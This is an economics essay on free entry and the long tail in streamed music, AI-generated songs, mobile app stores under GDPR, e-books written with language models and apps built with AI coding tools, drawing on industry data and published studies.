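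Under free entry, labels and musicians may gain little even when listeners gain a lot. In a post for LSE Business Review, Aguiar and Waldfogel argue for digital technology by pointing to its benefits to consumers. A reader asked in the comments whether musicians in the tail could sell enough to make a living.

### Where the streams go now

Streaming has since replaced most downloads, and the catalogue is now more than a hundred times the size of the one economists studied in 2011. The *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026) from Luminate, an industry data company, counted 253 million tracks on streaming services, up by 37.9 million in a year, and 5.1 trillion streams worldwide. About 106,000 new tracks arrived each day, 96.2% of them through independent distributors and services that let musicians release their own work.

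| Streams in 2025 | Number of tracks | Share of all tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 120.5 million | 48% |
| 11 to 100 | 62.6 million | 25% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 40.7 million | 16% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 26.5 million | 10% |
| more than 100,000 | 2.9 million | 1% |

Luminate's separate count of tracks with one to ten streams implies that about 55 million tracks had none. The 224 million tracks with no more than 1,000 streams must have accounted for less than 1% of listening, because they would have had only 48 billion streams in total if every one had reached the top of its bracket.

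At the other end, the 541,000 tracks with between one million and 50 million streams accounted for 49.4% of all streams. Another 12,000 or so had more than 50 million each, adding at least 19% of the total. The top 0.2% of tracks therefore accounted for at least two-thirds of listening.

By Anderson's method of counting, though, the tail is still large. A big physical shop carried about 10,000 tracks, close to the 12,000 with more than 50 million streams. The same brackets imply that those 12,000 tracks accounted for at most 40% of listening, so at least 60% went to music that such a shop would not have had room for. This is close to the 68% he calculated for Rhapsody, although worldwide figures make the tail look bigger than it would in any one country, where shops would stock more local hits. Most listening in the tail goes to songs with at least a million streams, which few people would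 call obscure.

Some of the new tracks have found listeners. In 2025, 1.9 million more tracks passed 1,000 streams than in 2024, and 6,800 more reached ten million. With 37.9 million tracks added, that is one more track past 1,000 streams for every 20 added, and one more past ten million for every 5,600. These rates probably overstate the new tracks' success, because total streaming also grew by 9.6%, which carried some older songs past each mark.

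It is harder to tell who made the new hits. Luminate's *Midyear Report* (2026) found that independent distributors had only about 5% of American streams among tracks with 100 million to 500 million plays, although their share of the number of tracks had held steady or grown at every level up to ten million plays. But Luminate counts distributors owned by the majors, such as The Orchard, as part of the majors, even though they distribute many independent labels' records. The figures therefore cannot show whether independent labels are still finding the artists that the majors miss.

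Musicians in the tail receive almost nothing. Since early 2024 Spotify has paid no royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in twelve months and has divided that money among the other tracks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* (2026). Nearly nine tracks in ten get fewer than 1,000 plays in a year, and Spotify said that 99.5% of its streams went to tracks above the threshold. If a thousand streams brought in $4, a song that cost $19 to make would need about 4,750 streams to recover its cost, and one that cost $1,800 would need 450,000.

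### AI-generated songs

Generators such as Suno and Udio produce a finished song from a written prompt, which makes each trial even cheaper. The French streaming service Deezer has used software to detect such songs since the beginning of 2025, and it publishes the results. Fully AI-generated tracks rose from 10% of its daily uploads at that point to 18% in April 2025 and 44% a year later, according to ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms* (2026). Belfiore's *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (2026) reported that their share passed half for the first time in July 2026. By October, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 of these tracks a day.

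In April 2025, Deezer received 20,000 AI tracks a day, 18% of all uploads, which leaves about 91,000 other tracks. In April 2026, it received 75,000 AI tracks a day, 44% of the total, which leaves about 95,000. Uploads of other music therefore barely changed, and AI songs account for most of the growth.

Few people choose to play AI tracks. Wendel (2026) reports in a Deezer announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, that they account for 1% to 3% of streams and that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters usually have bots play the tracks so that they can collect the royalties, and they spread the plays over many tracks because a handful with enormous play counts would attract attention. At the 85% rate, genuine listening to AI tracks would be between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams. Uploads made for fraud don't test a song's appeal, so the number of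 AI tracks greatly overstates the number of attempts to find a hit.

Deezer's own policy also holds down the listening figures. It removes AI-generated tracks from its automatic recommendations and keeps them out of its editors' playlists, and it had done this to more than 42 million tracks by August 2026. People can still find a good AI song through search or other sites, but the song has lost the main way Deezer's listeners find unfamiliar music. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies, which gives it an interest in presenting AI music as a problem.

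People still add these songs to their playlists. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 57% of about 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey of eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. In an earlier blind test by Deezer and the polling company Ipsos, 97% of people could not tell two AI songs from a human one. A single track in a large collection is weak evidence of interest, but many listeners evidently do not reject the music when they hear it.

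Their stated opinions are less favourable. A Luminate survey found that interest in AI music fell between May and November 2025 as some people's views turned from positive to negative, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). About a third of respondents were indifferent.

A few AI songs have become hits. "Papaoutai (Afro Soul)", a new version of a 2013 hit by the Belgian singer Stromae, tops Luminate's midyear ranking of tracks that musicians made wholly or partly with AI. The track, credited to Chill77, Unjaps and Mikeeysmind, had 228 million streams in the first 24 weeks of 2026 and ranked 282nd in the world. The fifth-ranked AI track, "Livin' on Borrowed Time" by the AI country act Breaking Rust, had 32 million and ranked 8,558th in the world. The top five together had about 412 million, or roughly 0.015% of the 2.8 trillion streams in the first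 half of the year.

Jaime Marconette of Luminate, quoted in the Associated Press article *Latin and country surge in the US* (Sherman, 2026), thinks that a few such hits can cause brief surges in listening but that AI songs have not so far changed people's habits in any deep or lasting way. The ranking also mixes songs that a person wrote with AI help and songs that came almost entirely from a prompt, so it is a poor guide to how often a prompt alone produces a hit.

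Storing all these tracks has begun to look like a burden to the services. Spotify removed more than 75 million spam tracks in 2025, and Deezer plans to delete tracks linked to fraud and those that nobody has played for several months. Anderson advised putting everything on sale, on the assumption that unwanted titles did no harm. Deleting unplayed songs saves a service trouble, but may also remove a few that listeners would have liked if they had found them.

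## Mobile app stores before AI coding tools

Software costs fell long before AI could write code. In March 2008, Apple released a free kit for writing iPhone programs and announced the App Store, the only store where outside developers could sell them (Apple, 2008). Publishing cost a developer $99 a year. Developers set their own prices and kept 70% of sales, while Apple paid for hosting and card processing. By June, people had downloaded the kit 250,000 times and Apple was preparing to open the store in 62 countries, according to Apple's *iPhone SDK Downloads Top 250,000* (2008). Google's store for Android phones, now called Google Play, charged developers a one-time $25 fee.

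Bresnahan, Davis and Yin point out in *Economic Value Creation in Mobile Applications* that phone makers and networks had already paid for most of what an app needs, so a developer had to add only the last piece. The app stores had cut the cost of delivery almost to nothing, but had only partly reduced the cost of building an app. Ershov (2021), in *Consumer Product Discovery Costs, Entry, Quality and Congestion in Online Markets*, cites estimates of a few thousand dollars for a simple app, up to $50,000 for one that connects to a database, and hundreds of thousands for an elaborate game.

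### How many apps appeared and who used them

The App Store opened in July 2008 with 500 apps and had more than 3,000 by September, according to Apple's *App Store Downloads Top 100 Million Worldwide* (2008). By 2013, Apple's store and Google Play each had about 750,000. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, counted 2.1 million apps on Google Play in July 2016 and 2.8 million at the end of 2017. Growth then stopped, and researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) put Apple's store at 1.96 million apps in the third quarter of 2018. MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025) gives almost the same number, 1,961,596, for the end of 2024, just before AI coding tools set off a new surge.

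Most of these apps had few users. Bresnahan and his co-authors used January 2013 data from a panel of about 5,000 American iPhone owners and 5,000 Android owners. On each platform, the top 20 apps accounted for about 80% of demand, and only about 700 of the 750,000 apps had enough use to appear in the data. The 80% probably describes something like time spent, since the paper's averages imply that the top 20 had at most 57% of monthly users. An app could be missing from the data without having failed, because it needed six users in the panel to appear, which corresponds to about 11,000 people nationwide. A tool with 300 paying driving instructors would not have appeared.

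In *Google Play Is Not a Long Tail Market* (2013), Nan Zhong and Florian Michahelles called Google's store a superstar store, meaning one dominated by hits. Downloads were still concentrated in the third quarter of 2019, when the top 1% of publishers accounted for 80% of 29.6 billion downloads, according to Sensor Tower's *The Top 1% of App Publishers Generate 80% of All New Installs*. The share of apps with at least 1,000 downloads fell from 30% in 2014 to 26% in 2018.

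As with Anderson's shop, the number rose even though the percentage fell. The two stores together grew from 2.2 million to 3.4 million apps over those four years, so the number of apps past 1,000 downloads rose from about 660,000 to about 880,000. Many of these apps stayed small. Appfigures' *By the Numbers* (2023) covered every app that had more than 100 downloads in a single month of 2023. About 48% had fewer than 1,000, another 33% had between 1,000 and 10,000, and only 21 apps had more than ten million.

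Revenue was more concentrated still. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* cites an estimate, without giving its year, that the top 1% of earning publishers take about 94% of revenue in Apple's American store. It also reports that the average smartphone owner uses about 30 apps a month, a number that has hardly changed while the stores have grown. Its model shows what happens when attention is fixed and entry is free:

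> average attention per app = cost of entry ÷ revenue per unit of attention

If an app costs $10,000 to launch and earns $2 per user, developers keep launching apps until the average app has 5,000 users, just enough to break even. If the cost falls to $1,000, the average drops to 500 users, and the average developer still only breaks even.

### Rankings and discovery

A phone screen shows only a few apps at a time, so most developers depended on the stores' lists. In surveys that Ershov cites, 58% of Android users found new apps by browsing the store and 25% by looking at its lists of popular or top-rated apps. Developers believed that Apple's list counted downloads over the previous 24 hours and Google's over about eight days. Appearing on a list could therefore bring an app more downloads, which helped keep it there.

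Carare (2012), in *The Impact of Bestseller Rank on Demand*, measured the effect of rank with daily data on Apple's top 100 paid apps. Buyers would pay about $4.50 more for a top-ranked app than for the same app unranked, which is more than the $3.30 average price of a paid app on Google Play. The effect shrank steeply below the first few places but still mattered in the upper half of the list.

Of the 50 most downloaded free iPhone apps on a given day, about 30 had dropped off the list a month later and 41 a year later. Google's list changed more slowly, with 13 apps gone after a month and 28 after a year. Bresnahan and his colleagues took concentration and rapid turnover together as a sign that apps of every kind, from games to banking, were competing for the same few visible places. Some apps must also have left the list because everyone who wanted them already had them, but the economists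 thought turnover was too fast for that to be the main reason.

In March 2014, Google split the six game categories in its app store into 18 and left the other categories alone. Before that, someone who wanted a simple card game had to scroll past slot machine games. Ershov used the change to test how much discovery matters, comparing games with other apps before and after it. Downloads rose most for the kinds of game that had lacked their own category, such as music games. When Google separated casino games from card games, the casino games, which were fewer, gained more. Ershov used the term congestion for the way each extra app in a category makes the others harder to see.

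Developers responded by releasing about a third more new games, relative to other apps. *The Effects of Consumer Search Costs on Entry and Quality* (Ershov, 2018), an earlier version of the study, found that most of the additional games were niche products and that the average quality of new games fell. Building a game cost the same in April 2014 as in February, so the difficulty of finding games had been keeping some niche products out of the market.

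Users gained modestly from app variety. The American Economic Association's *Product variety and congestion effects online* (2024) puts the gain at nearly $70 million a year for more than 100 million American users, or less than a dollar each, and says that congestion took away almost half. The published article, Ershov's *Variety-Based Congestion in Online Markets* (2024), estimates that congestion reduced the gain by 40%.

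Search later gave more apps a chance to be seen. In an average week of 2024, about 169,000 apps appeared among the top ten results for at least 1,000 App Store searches, according to *Apple's 2024 App Store Report* (iClarified, 2025). Over the whole year, 1.38 million apps did, equivalent to 70% of the store. Some of those searches must have come from people who already knew the app and searched for it by name.

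### A privacy law that made apps more expensive

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires anyone handling Europeans' personal data to protect it and delete it on request, and limits its use without consent. Fines can reach 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. For app developers, the law meant legal advice, extra programming and often less income from targeted advertising. In a 2019 survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to release an app they had already developed.

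Waldfogel, who measured the random long tail in music with Aguiar, also worked on the app study, which compares GDPR to digitization in reverse. The law raised the cost of offering an app and lowered its expected income, so apps needed larger audiences to break even and developers stopped launching those with marginal prospects. As with songs, the value of the missing apps depends on how well developers can forecast success. If they could not forecast it at all, the number of later successes would fall by the same percentage as launches.

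The economists followed 4.1 million Google Play apps every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. They measured success by installations, which Google publishes in ranges, and treated the number of ratings as a proxy for usage.

| Apps launched after the law, compared with before | Change |
|---|---|
| Number of new apps | −47.2% |
| New apps that reached 10,000 installations | −43.7% |
| New apps that reached 100,000 installations | −40.0% |
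| Use of new apps, relative to the number of Android users | −45.3% |

Successes fell almost as much as launches. Before the law, about 200,000 apps launched each quarter, of which roughly 20% reached 10,000 installations within a year and 5% reached 100,000. The percentage declines imply that about 94,000 fewer apps then launched each quarter. Around 17,500 of the missing apps would have reached 10,000 installations and 4,000 would have reached 100,000. Those success rates, 19% and 4%, are barely below the rates for all new apps, so apps that looked marginal at launch were almost as likely to succeed, on average, as any other.

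Once an app was on sale, its developer knew how many users it had. The number of apps on Google Play fell by almost a million, or 32%, between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018, but the apps that left had accounted for only about 3% of use.

To estimate the loss to users, the economists used the same kind of demand model as the music study. For apps, the substitution measure σ came to 0.361. If apps disappear at random, a good approximation is:

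> share of consumer surplus left ≈ (share of apps left)^(1 − σ)

With 52.8% of apps left, this gives 0.528^0.639, or about 0.66, a loss of about a third. The full model, which allows for people who install nothing new, gives a loss of 32% in the long run, when every app on sale dates from after the law. If apps were closer substitutes, with σ at 0.75, about the value for songs, the loss would be 13%.

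The estimated 32% loss to users also assumes that developers cannot forecast an app's quality at all. They can probably forecast it a little, since the number of successful apps fell slightly less than the number of launches. A correlation of 0.12 between expected and actual quality reproduces this pattern and cuts the loss to 17.5%. This is the safer figure, but the result is sensitive, since even very poor forecasting nearly halves the loss. Society lost less than users did, because the missing apps would have cost money to build. Janßen and her co-authors calculate that if users' gains were less than 28% of the paper's estimate, the store had too many apps even before the law.

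The Oxford researchers doubt that the law caused the departures. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it began its first large removal of outdated ones. In late March 2018, two months before the law took effect, 116,654 apps disappeared from its store in one day. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store had no comparable fall. The economists' data support this objection, because developers in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, withdrew apps at about the same rate as European developers. The estimate that the law caused a third of apps to leave is therefore probably too high.

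The fall in launches is harder to attribute to Google, because launches on Apple's store also halved. The cause matters less for the long-tail theory than the loss of successful apps that came with it. But the study has no unaffected group of apps for comparison, so the effect of anything else that made it harder for new apps to win users after 2018 would look like a result of fewer launches.

### What still cost money

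Bresnahan and colleagues found that the platforms had sharply reduced the technical costs of entry but left marketing costs very high. Developers bought downloads to climb the rankings. A game maker could pay a firm such as Tapjoy, which then paid the developer of a second game to offer its players virtual coins for installing the first. Developers also advertised heavily to one another's users. Among popular apps that carried banner advertisements in January 2013, more than 80% showed one for an app, and 37% showed one for anything else. Companies with existing customers had less need to do this. An airline, for example, could tell its passengers about its app. The economists concluded that the stores gave established firms the advantage, although many people had expected newcomers to have it.

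Apps also needed regular updates to keep users interested and, once Google began removing outdated apps, to stay on sale. The American Marketing Association (2018) put the average investment in an app at $140,000 and average revenue at $3,200 to $8,100 a month. At those rates, an app would take 17 to 44 months to recover the investment, even if the developer spent nothing more on it. A few hits raise such averages, so the typical app probably did worse.

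Apple's and Google's app stores both took 30% of sales. The invented firm that sells a $600 annual subscription to a trade of 200 businesses needs 178 customers if its program costs $40,000 to build. If every customer paid through an app store, the commission would be $180 a year each. If the store's hosting and payment services also halved the $200 annual cost of serving a customer, the firm would keep $320 a year per customer instead of $400, and would need 242 customers, more than the whole trade. In 2021, Apple and Google cut the commission to 15% for small developers, which would lower the number needed to 172.

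## E-books written with language models

Apps had become cheap to publish but were still fairly expensive to build. E-books were in a similar position from November 2007, when Amazon launched the Kindle and the service now called Kindle Direct Publishing, which lets anyone put a book on sale at almost no cost. Authors still had to write their books. Large language models, which reached the general public with ChatGPT in late 2022, reduced that work, and at least one company now promises a formatted book in under half an hour.

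In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) studied how e-book releases changed as language models spread and whether the extra books were any good. Waldfogel had worked on the music and app studies, which addressed the same question about quality. They used Amazon's search page to count new English-language e-books in 30 categories. Releases stayed near 100,000 a month from 2020 to mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. Most of the fastest-growing categories were non-fiction. The busiest month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022, and 5.3 times as many self-help books. In education and teaching, the number fell slightly.

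### Measuring use

Reimers and Waldfogel counted how many people had rated each book instead of using sales figures. Because a book from December 2025 has had much less time to collect ratings than one from 2020, they recorded the ratings of a random sample of 331,360 books on 6 February 2026 and again on 5 April. They used the change to calculate how fast books of each age gain ratings, then projected every book's total to six years after release.

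Ratings are only a rough guide to sales. In older data, the correlation between log ratings and log sales was about 0.4 a month after release and 0.6 after seven months. Ratings are therefore least reliable for the newest books, which are also the most likely to contain AI text.

The economists then ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of the books through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. They counted a book as an AI book unless Pangram classified the whole preview as human-written. Only about 5% of previews were classified as a mixture. The share of AI books was close to zero until the end of 2022. In 2025 it averaged 53% and passed 60% during the year.

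AI books drew 61% fewer ratings than other books released in the same category and month. They averaged 4.22 stars, against 4.46 for the others. Their sales ranks were also worse, so the smaller number of ratings can't be explained only by readers rating them less often.

Readers can end up with more good books even if average quality falls. Suppose that releases in a category double from 1,000 to 2,000 and the mix of good and bad stays the same. The 100th-best book is now as good as the 50th-best used to be. If the mix also gets worse, the 100th-best book may improve or decline, depending on which change is larger. Reimers and Waldfogel therefore compared books at the same rank within their category and month. Among the top 200, faster growth in releases had no detectable effect on use. Further down, use rose with the number of releases. Beyond rank 600, a category with 10% more releases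 had about 12% more ratings at any given rank.

### The gain to readers

Reimers and Waldfogel estimated the value of the extra books with a nested logit, the same kind of demand model that the music and app studies used. The model estimates each product's appeal from how many people choose it. They took the substitution measure σ, 0.443, from their earlier work on books. They then calculated how much consumer surplus readers would lose if each year's releases did not include the AI books.

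As with apps, there is a good approximation for the result:

> surplus without AI books ÷ surplus with them ≈ (other books' share of use)^(1 − σ)

Working backwards from the published gains, this formula gives the share of use that went to AI books:

| Year of release | New e-books | Share with AI text | AI books' share of use (implied) | Gain in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1% | 0.4% |
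| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 6% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 12% | 7.2% |

AI more than doubled the number of new books in 2025, but readers gained only about 7%. The gain would be 3.2% if books were much closer substitutes (σ = 0.75) and 9.8% if they were more distant ones (σ = 0.25).

The same formula can test the random long tail, the gain that Aguiar and Waldfogel found in recorded music. If nobody could tell good books from bad before release, and AI had only allowed more attempts, AI books would be as good on average as the others. They would then have had 53% of the use, and the gain would have been roughly 50%, about seven times the actual gain.

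The gain is still larger than a purely conventional long tail would bring. If AI had added only books that their authors could tell were worse than anything already worth publishing, the gain would have been close to zero, because most e-books already had very few readers. But some AI books did much better, and by 2025 they had begun to appear among the most used books, where there had been none in 2023.

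The 7% gain is a share of the surplus from books released in 2025. Readers can also choose from millions of older books, so the gain is a smaller share of everything they get from books. The calculation overstates the gain by assuming that nobody would have written any of the AI books without AI. Some authors would have, though probably not many, since the number of new books without AI text stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 million a year from 2022 to 2025.

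The estimated gain in consumer surplus has fallen as the method changed. In the first version of their paper, from January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) did not use an AI detector and put the eventual gain at between a quarter and a half. A later summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates the paper, gives lower figures. According to that summary, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), consumer surplus would have fallen by 13% if the number of books had stayed the same while quality declined. With the actual growth in releases it rose by about 5%, and it would rise by about 10% if output stayed at three times the old level. The 7% estimate comes from the May 2026 version, the first of these to compare AI books directly with the rest. In a later revision, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel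 (2026) give no percentage in the abstract and write that AI books raised consumer surplus "only modestly".

### Who writes with AI

AI books could be less popular because AI makes a book worse or because weaker authors are more likely to use it. To separate the two, Reimers and Waldfogel collected every book released since 2008 in eight small subcategories, including mysteries with women sleuths and American travel. They ran the detector on 9,120 recent books from these subcategories and traced each author's career.

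More than 40% of the books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI-generated text, compared with about 10% of those by established authors. Among established authors, those whose earlier books had sold poorly used AI more.

The economists then compared books by the same author. In 2025, AI books had 78% fewer ratings than other books overall, but only 29% fewer than other books by the same author. They calculate that 35% to 40% of the gap remains when the author is held constant, so most of it reflects which authors use AI.

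AI may not account for all of the 29% either. An author might use it for a quick side project and write the books they care about unaided. The comparison also relies on authors who published both kinds of book after 2022, and it leaves out established authors with more than ten titles, some of whom may be the heaviest users of AI.

The overall gap is narrowing. AI books had 89% fewer ratings than other books in 2023 and 78% fewer in 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel also found that the gap between AI books and other books by the same author shrank from about 35% to 29%, and they attributed this to better language models. The evidence for that explanation is weak, because the change is well within the margin of error and almost disappears when they allow for how many AI books an author has already published. Most of the narrowing in the overall gap seems to come from better authors starting to use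 AI. The abstract of the later revision no longer mentions that the gap is shrinking.

Established authors have not retreated. Their output began to rise in 2024, and they published as many books without AI text as before.

### The genre-fiction study

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached a gloomier conclusion about self-published novels. The researchers studied romance, fantasy, thrillers and other genre fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026. They dropped novels whose Amazon sales rank had never been better than 1.5 million and drew a random sample from the rest in proportion to each genre's output. They got the full text of 14,419 books by emailing authors, borrowing from libraries and buying copies, and ran every chapter through Pangram. One of the five largest publishers supplied daily sales estimates.

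The table covers advance orders and the first 90 days on sale:

| Text that Pangram flagged as AI | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Novels in the last row had a smaller share of sales than of titles, but their share of each quarter's sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The pattern changes little if the dividing line is moved from 25%. With the line at 10%, these novels made up 24.9% of titles and 16.1% of sales, and with the line at 50%, they made up 15.0% of titles and 7.9% of sales.

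The main result is that the number of novels with sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling title fell by more than half. This comparison exaggerates the effect of AI because the sample contains only novels released since January 2023. It held three months of releases in the first quarter and more than three years of releases in the last. If authors had published the same number of novels every quarter, the catalogue would still have grown 13-fold, and revenue would have grown less because older novels usually sell fewer copies than new ones.

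Chakrabarty et al. offer a better test by comparing books over the same period after release. Revenue per selling title over that period fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in six of eight genres. For novels with no AI text, it fell in seven, so poorly selling AI books pulling down the average cannot be the only cause. Revenue for these novels rose by 35% in the remaining genre, fantasy, supernatural and horror, where AI text appeared last and was least common.

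This fits the explanation that AI books take sales from human authors, but the comparison rests on eight genres that differ in many other ways. The result also seems at odds with Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that the use of human-written books held steady, though they measured projected ratings for all kinds of e-book rather than early revenue from self-published fiction. Romance readers may be unusually willing to switch from one new book to another. In the fiction study, AI novels did relatively better in genres with more titles in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, where readers pay nothing extra to try an unfamiliar author.

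The most successful AI novel earned $643,000 from 80,431 copies in its first year, and one pen name earned $1.7 million from eight titles, both before Amazon's share. These sales are consistent with the finding that the top 200 books in a category are no better than before, since a successful AI novel can take the place of another novel that would have sold just as well.

These hits also don't seem to serve neglected tastes. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. Such phrases covered 45.0% of the text of the 50 top-earning AI novels, 37.7% of the text of the top 50 with no AI text, and an average of 19.1% of the text of 200 award-winning literary novels. This overlap does not prove copying, but it suggests that the most successful AI novels resemble existing genre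 fiction even more closely than their human-written rivals do. Neither study examined subject matter in the non-fiction categories, where growth was fastest, so they don't show whether new travel books, for example, cover small towns that had no guide or add to the existing guides to Paris.

### What producers earn

Lower writing costs reduce the number of copies a book must sell to break even. The author in the earlier example, who earned $2 a copy and valued the work at $10,000, needed 5,000 sales. If a language model cut the cost of the work to $200, the author would need 100.

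Coral Hart, a pseudonymous romance writer, published more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in a year and reportedly sold about 50,000 copies. That is about 250 copies per novel, enough to repay a day or two of writing but far too few to repay months. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing*, drawing on a *New York Times* interview, reports that Bill Johns had 445 books on sale, all written by ChatGPT, and that some had never sold a copy. He tried to produce ten a week, the most Amazon then allowed.

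Chakrabarty and colleagues followed 824 pen names after each one's first novel with substantial AI text, and fewer than half (385) released another. Three-quarters of those 385 increased their monthly output, and the most active quarter of the group produced 60.5% of the later AI novels. One person can write under several names, so production is probably more concentrated than this.

Amazon has since limited each producer to two titles a week in each format, according to Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026). Entangled Text sells writing software, and its article is about Amazon's rule on disclosing AI use, which it found unchanged since September 2023. The two-title cap makes little difference to an ordinary novelist but would cut most of the output of a producer like Johns.

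### What detectors and readers miss

Both studies depend on Pangram. The research group Epoch AI tested version 3.3.2 on 495 passages that people had written before ChatGPT existed, and Pangram flagged none of them as AI-written. It also caught all 297 passages that language models wrote from a short, plain request. When the researchers gave a model five samples of an author's work and asked it to imitate the style, Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, including a quarter of the scientific passages but only one of the 99 pieces of fiction.

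*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that Pangram was the only tool tested that kept false alarms to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. The paper also warned that permitted uses of AI, such as correcting grammar, can be hard to distinguish from other uses. Some of the novels with a little AI text may therefore be human work tidied up with a language model. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* points out that a low rate of false alarms does not show that a detector catches most AI text.

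Detectors are much less likely to catch text from a model trained on one author's books. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites work by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon in which leading detectors flagged 97% of literary prose from ordinary prompts but only 3% from a model trained this way. Dibia thinks commercial AI books are probably closer to the trained model's prose.

Detectors have probably not missed a large share of AI books. If authors had kept publishing without AI at the 2022 rate, AI would account for 58% of the books released in 2025, close to the 53% that Pangram found. But a few missed books could matter a great deal if they were popular, and authors who make the effort to disguise AI text may also put more work into the book. If 5% of the use credited to human-written books really went to undetected AI books, AI's share of use in 2025 would rise from 12% to 16%,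 and readers' gain would rise from about 7% to 10%.

Buyers have even less information than the researchers. Amazon requires authors to tell it when a book contains AI-generated text, but it does not tell customers. Dibia analysed 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that in 4.4% of them the reviewer accused the author of using AI. For books about generative AI, the figure was 35.1%. Two of the books that drew this accusation came out before ChatGPT existed, so some readers evidently use "AI-generated" to mean badly written.

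These suspicions had no visible effect on sales rank. The book that drew the most accusations, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, averaged 4.1 stars from 4,603 reviewers and ranked second in its category. However, Dibia's sample contained only bestsellers, so it excludes any book that suspicion had kept off the lists.

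## Apps built with AI coding tools, 2025 and 2026

Language models lowered the cost of writing books first and the cost of building apps a little later. In 2022, autocomplete tools began suggesting code as developers typed, but developers still had to work out what to write and where it belonged. Coding agents, which came into wide use in 2025, took over much of that work.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks their progress by time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 it was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, and estimated that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

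The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the estimated human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that large would put the 27-hour estimate anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

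One developer's experience gives more direct evidence of cost than time horizons, which measure difficulty. *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, describes Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago who had never made a mobile app. He spent five weeks building a news reader with AI tools and two more preparing it for Apple's store. His next app, Stampa, which turns photographs into digital postage stamps, took about a week. If his time is worth $2,000 a week, his cost fell from $14,000 to about $2,000, though some of the savings must have come from what he learned the first time.

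By July 2026, Stampa had 20,000 downloads and had made about $3,000, or 15 cents a download. At that rate, it needed about 13,300 downloads to repay a week's work. If the app had taken seven weeks to build, it would have needed 93,000, and Pérez would have lost money. The news reader had 1,300 downloads and made $500 in profit, which would not have covered one week's work.

### From lines of code to releases

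Most of the saving is in writing code, but an app needs more than code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain carries through to the finished product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and combined its public records with Microsoft's confidential data on who used its Copilot tools. Other tools leave evidence of their use. Claude Code, for example, reads a settings file with a distinctive name, so the date a developer first added one shows roughly when they started using it.

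The economists ran a matched event study, pairing each adopter with a similar developer who never adopted the tool and who was active at the same time of year, one year earlier. They compared the pair's weekly output over the 11 weeks before adoption and the 30 weeks after, measuring each developer against their own earlier average. They took the comparison group from the previous year because many developers in 2025 who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately.

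The table shows the change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Supervised agents are coding agents that work while the developer watches and approves each step.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +11% | +65% |
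| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | +10% | +20% |

Autonomous agents, which work on tasks alone, added a further 34% to commits. Together, the three kinds of tool added about 180% to commits, 50% to projects and 30% to releases.

If the developers worked the same hours as before, these figures imply that supervised agents cut the cost of a line of code by 88% but the cost of a release by only 17%. The cost of a release matters far more for the break-even audience, because customers can only buy software that has been released.

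People may start using a new tool just as they get busier, which would exaggerate its effect. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on Docker, a packaging tool without AI. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. Even if that whole increase came from busy periods, it would explain only about a fifth of the 109% increase measured for supervised agents.

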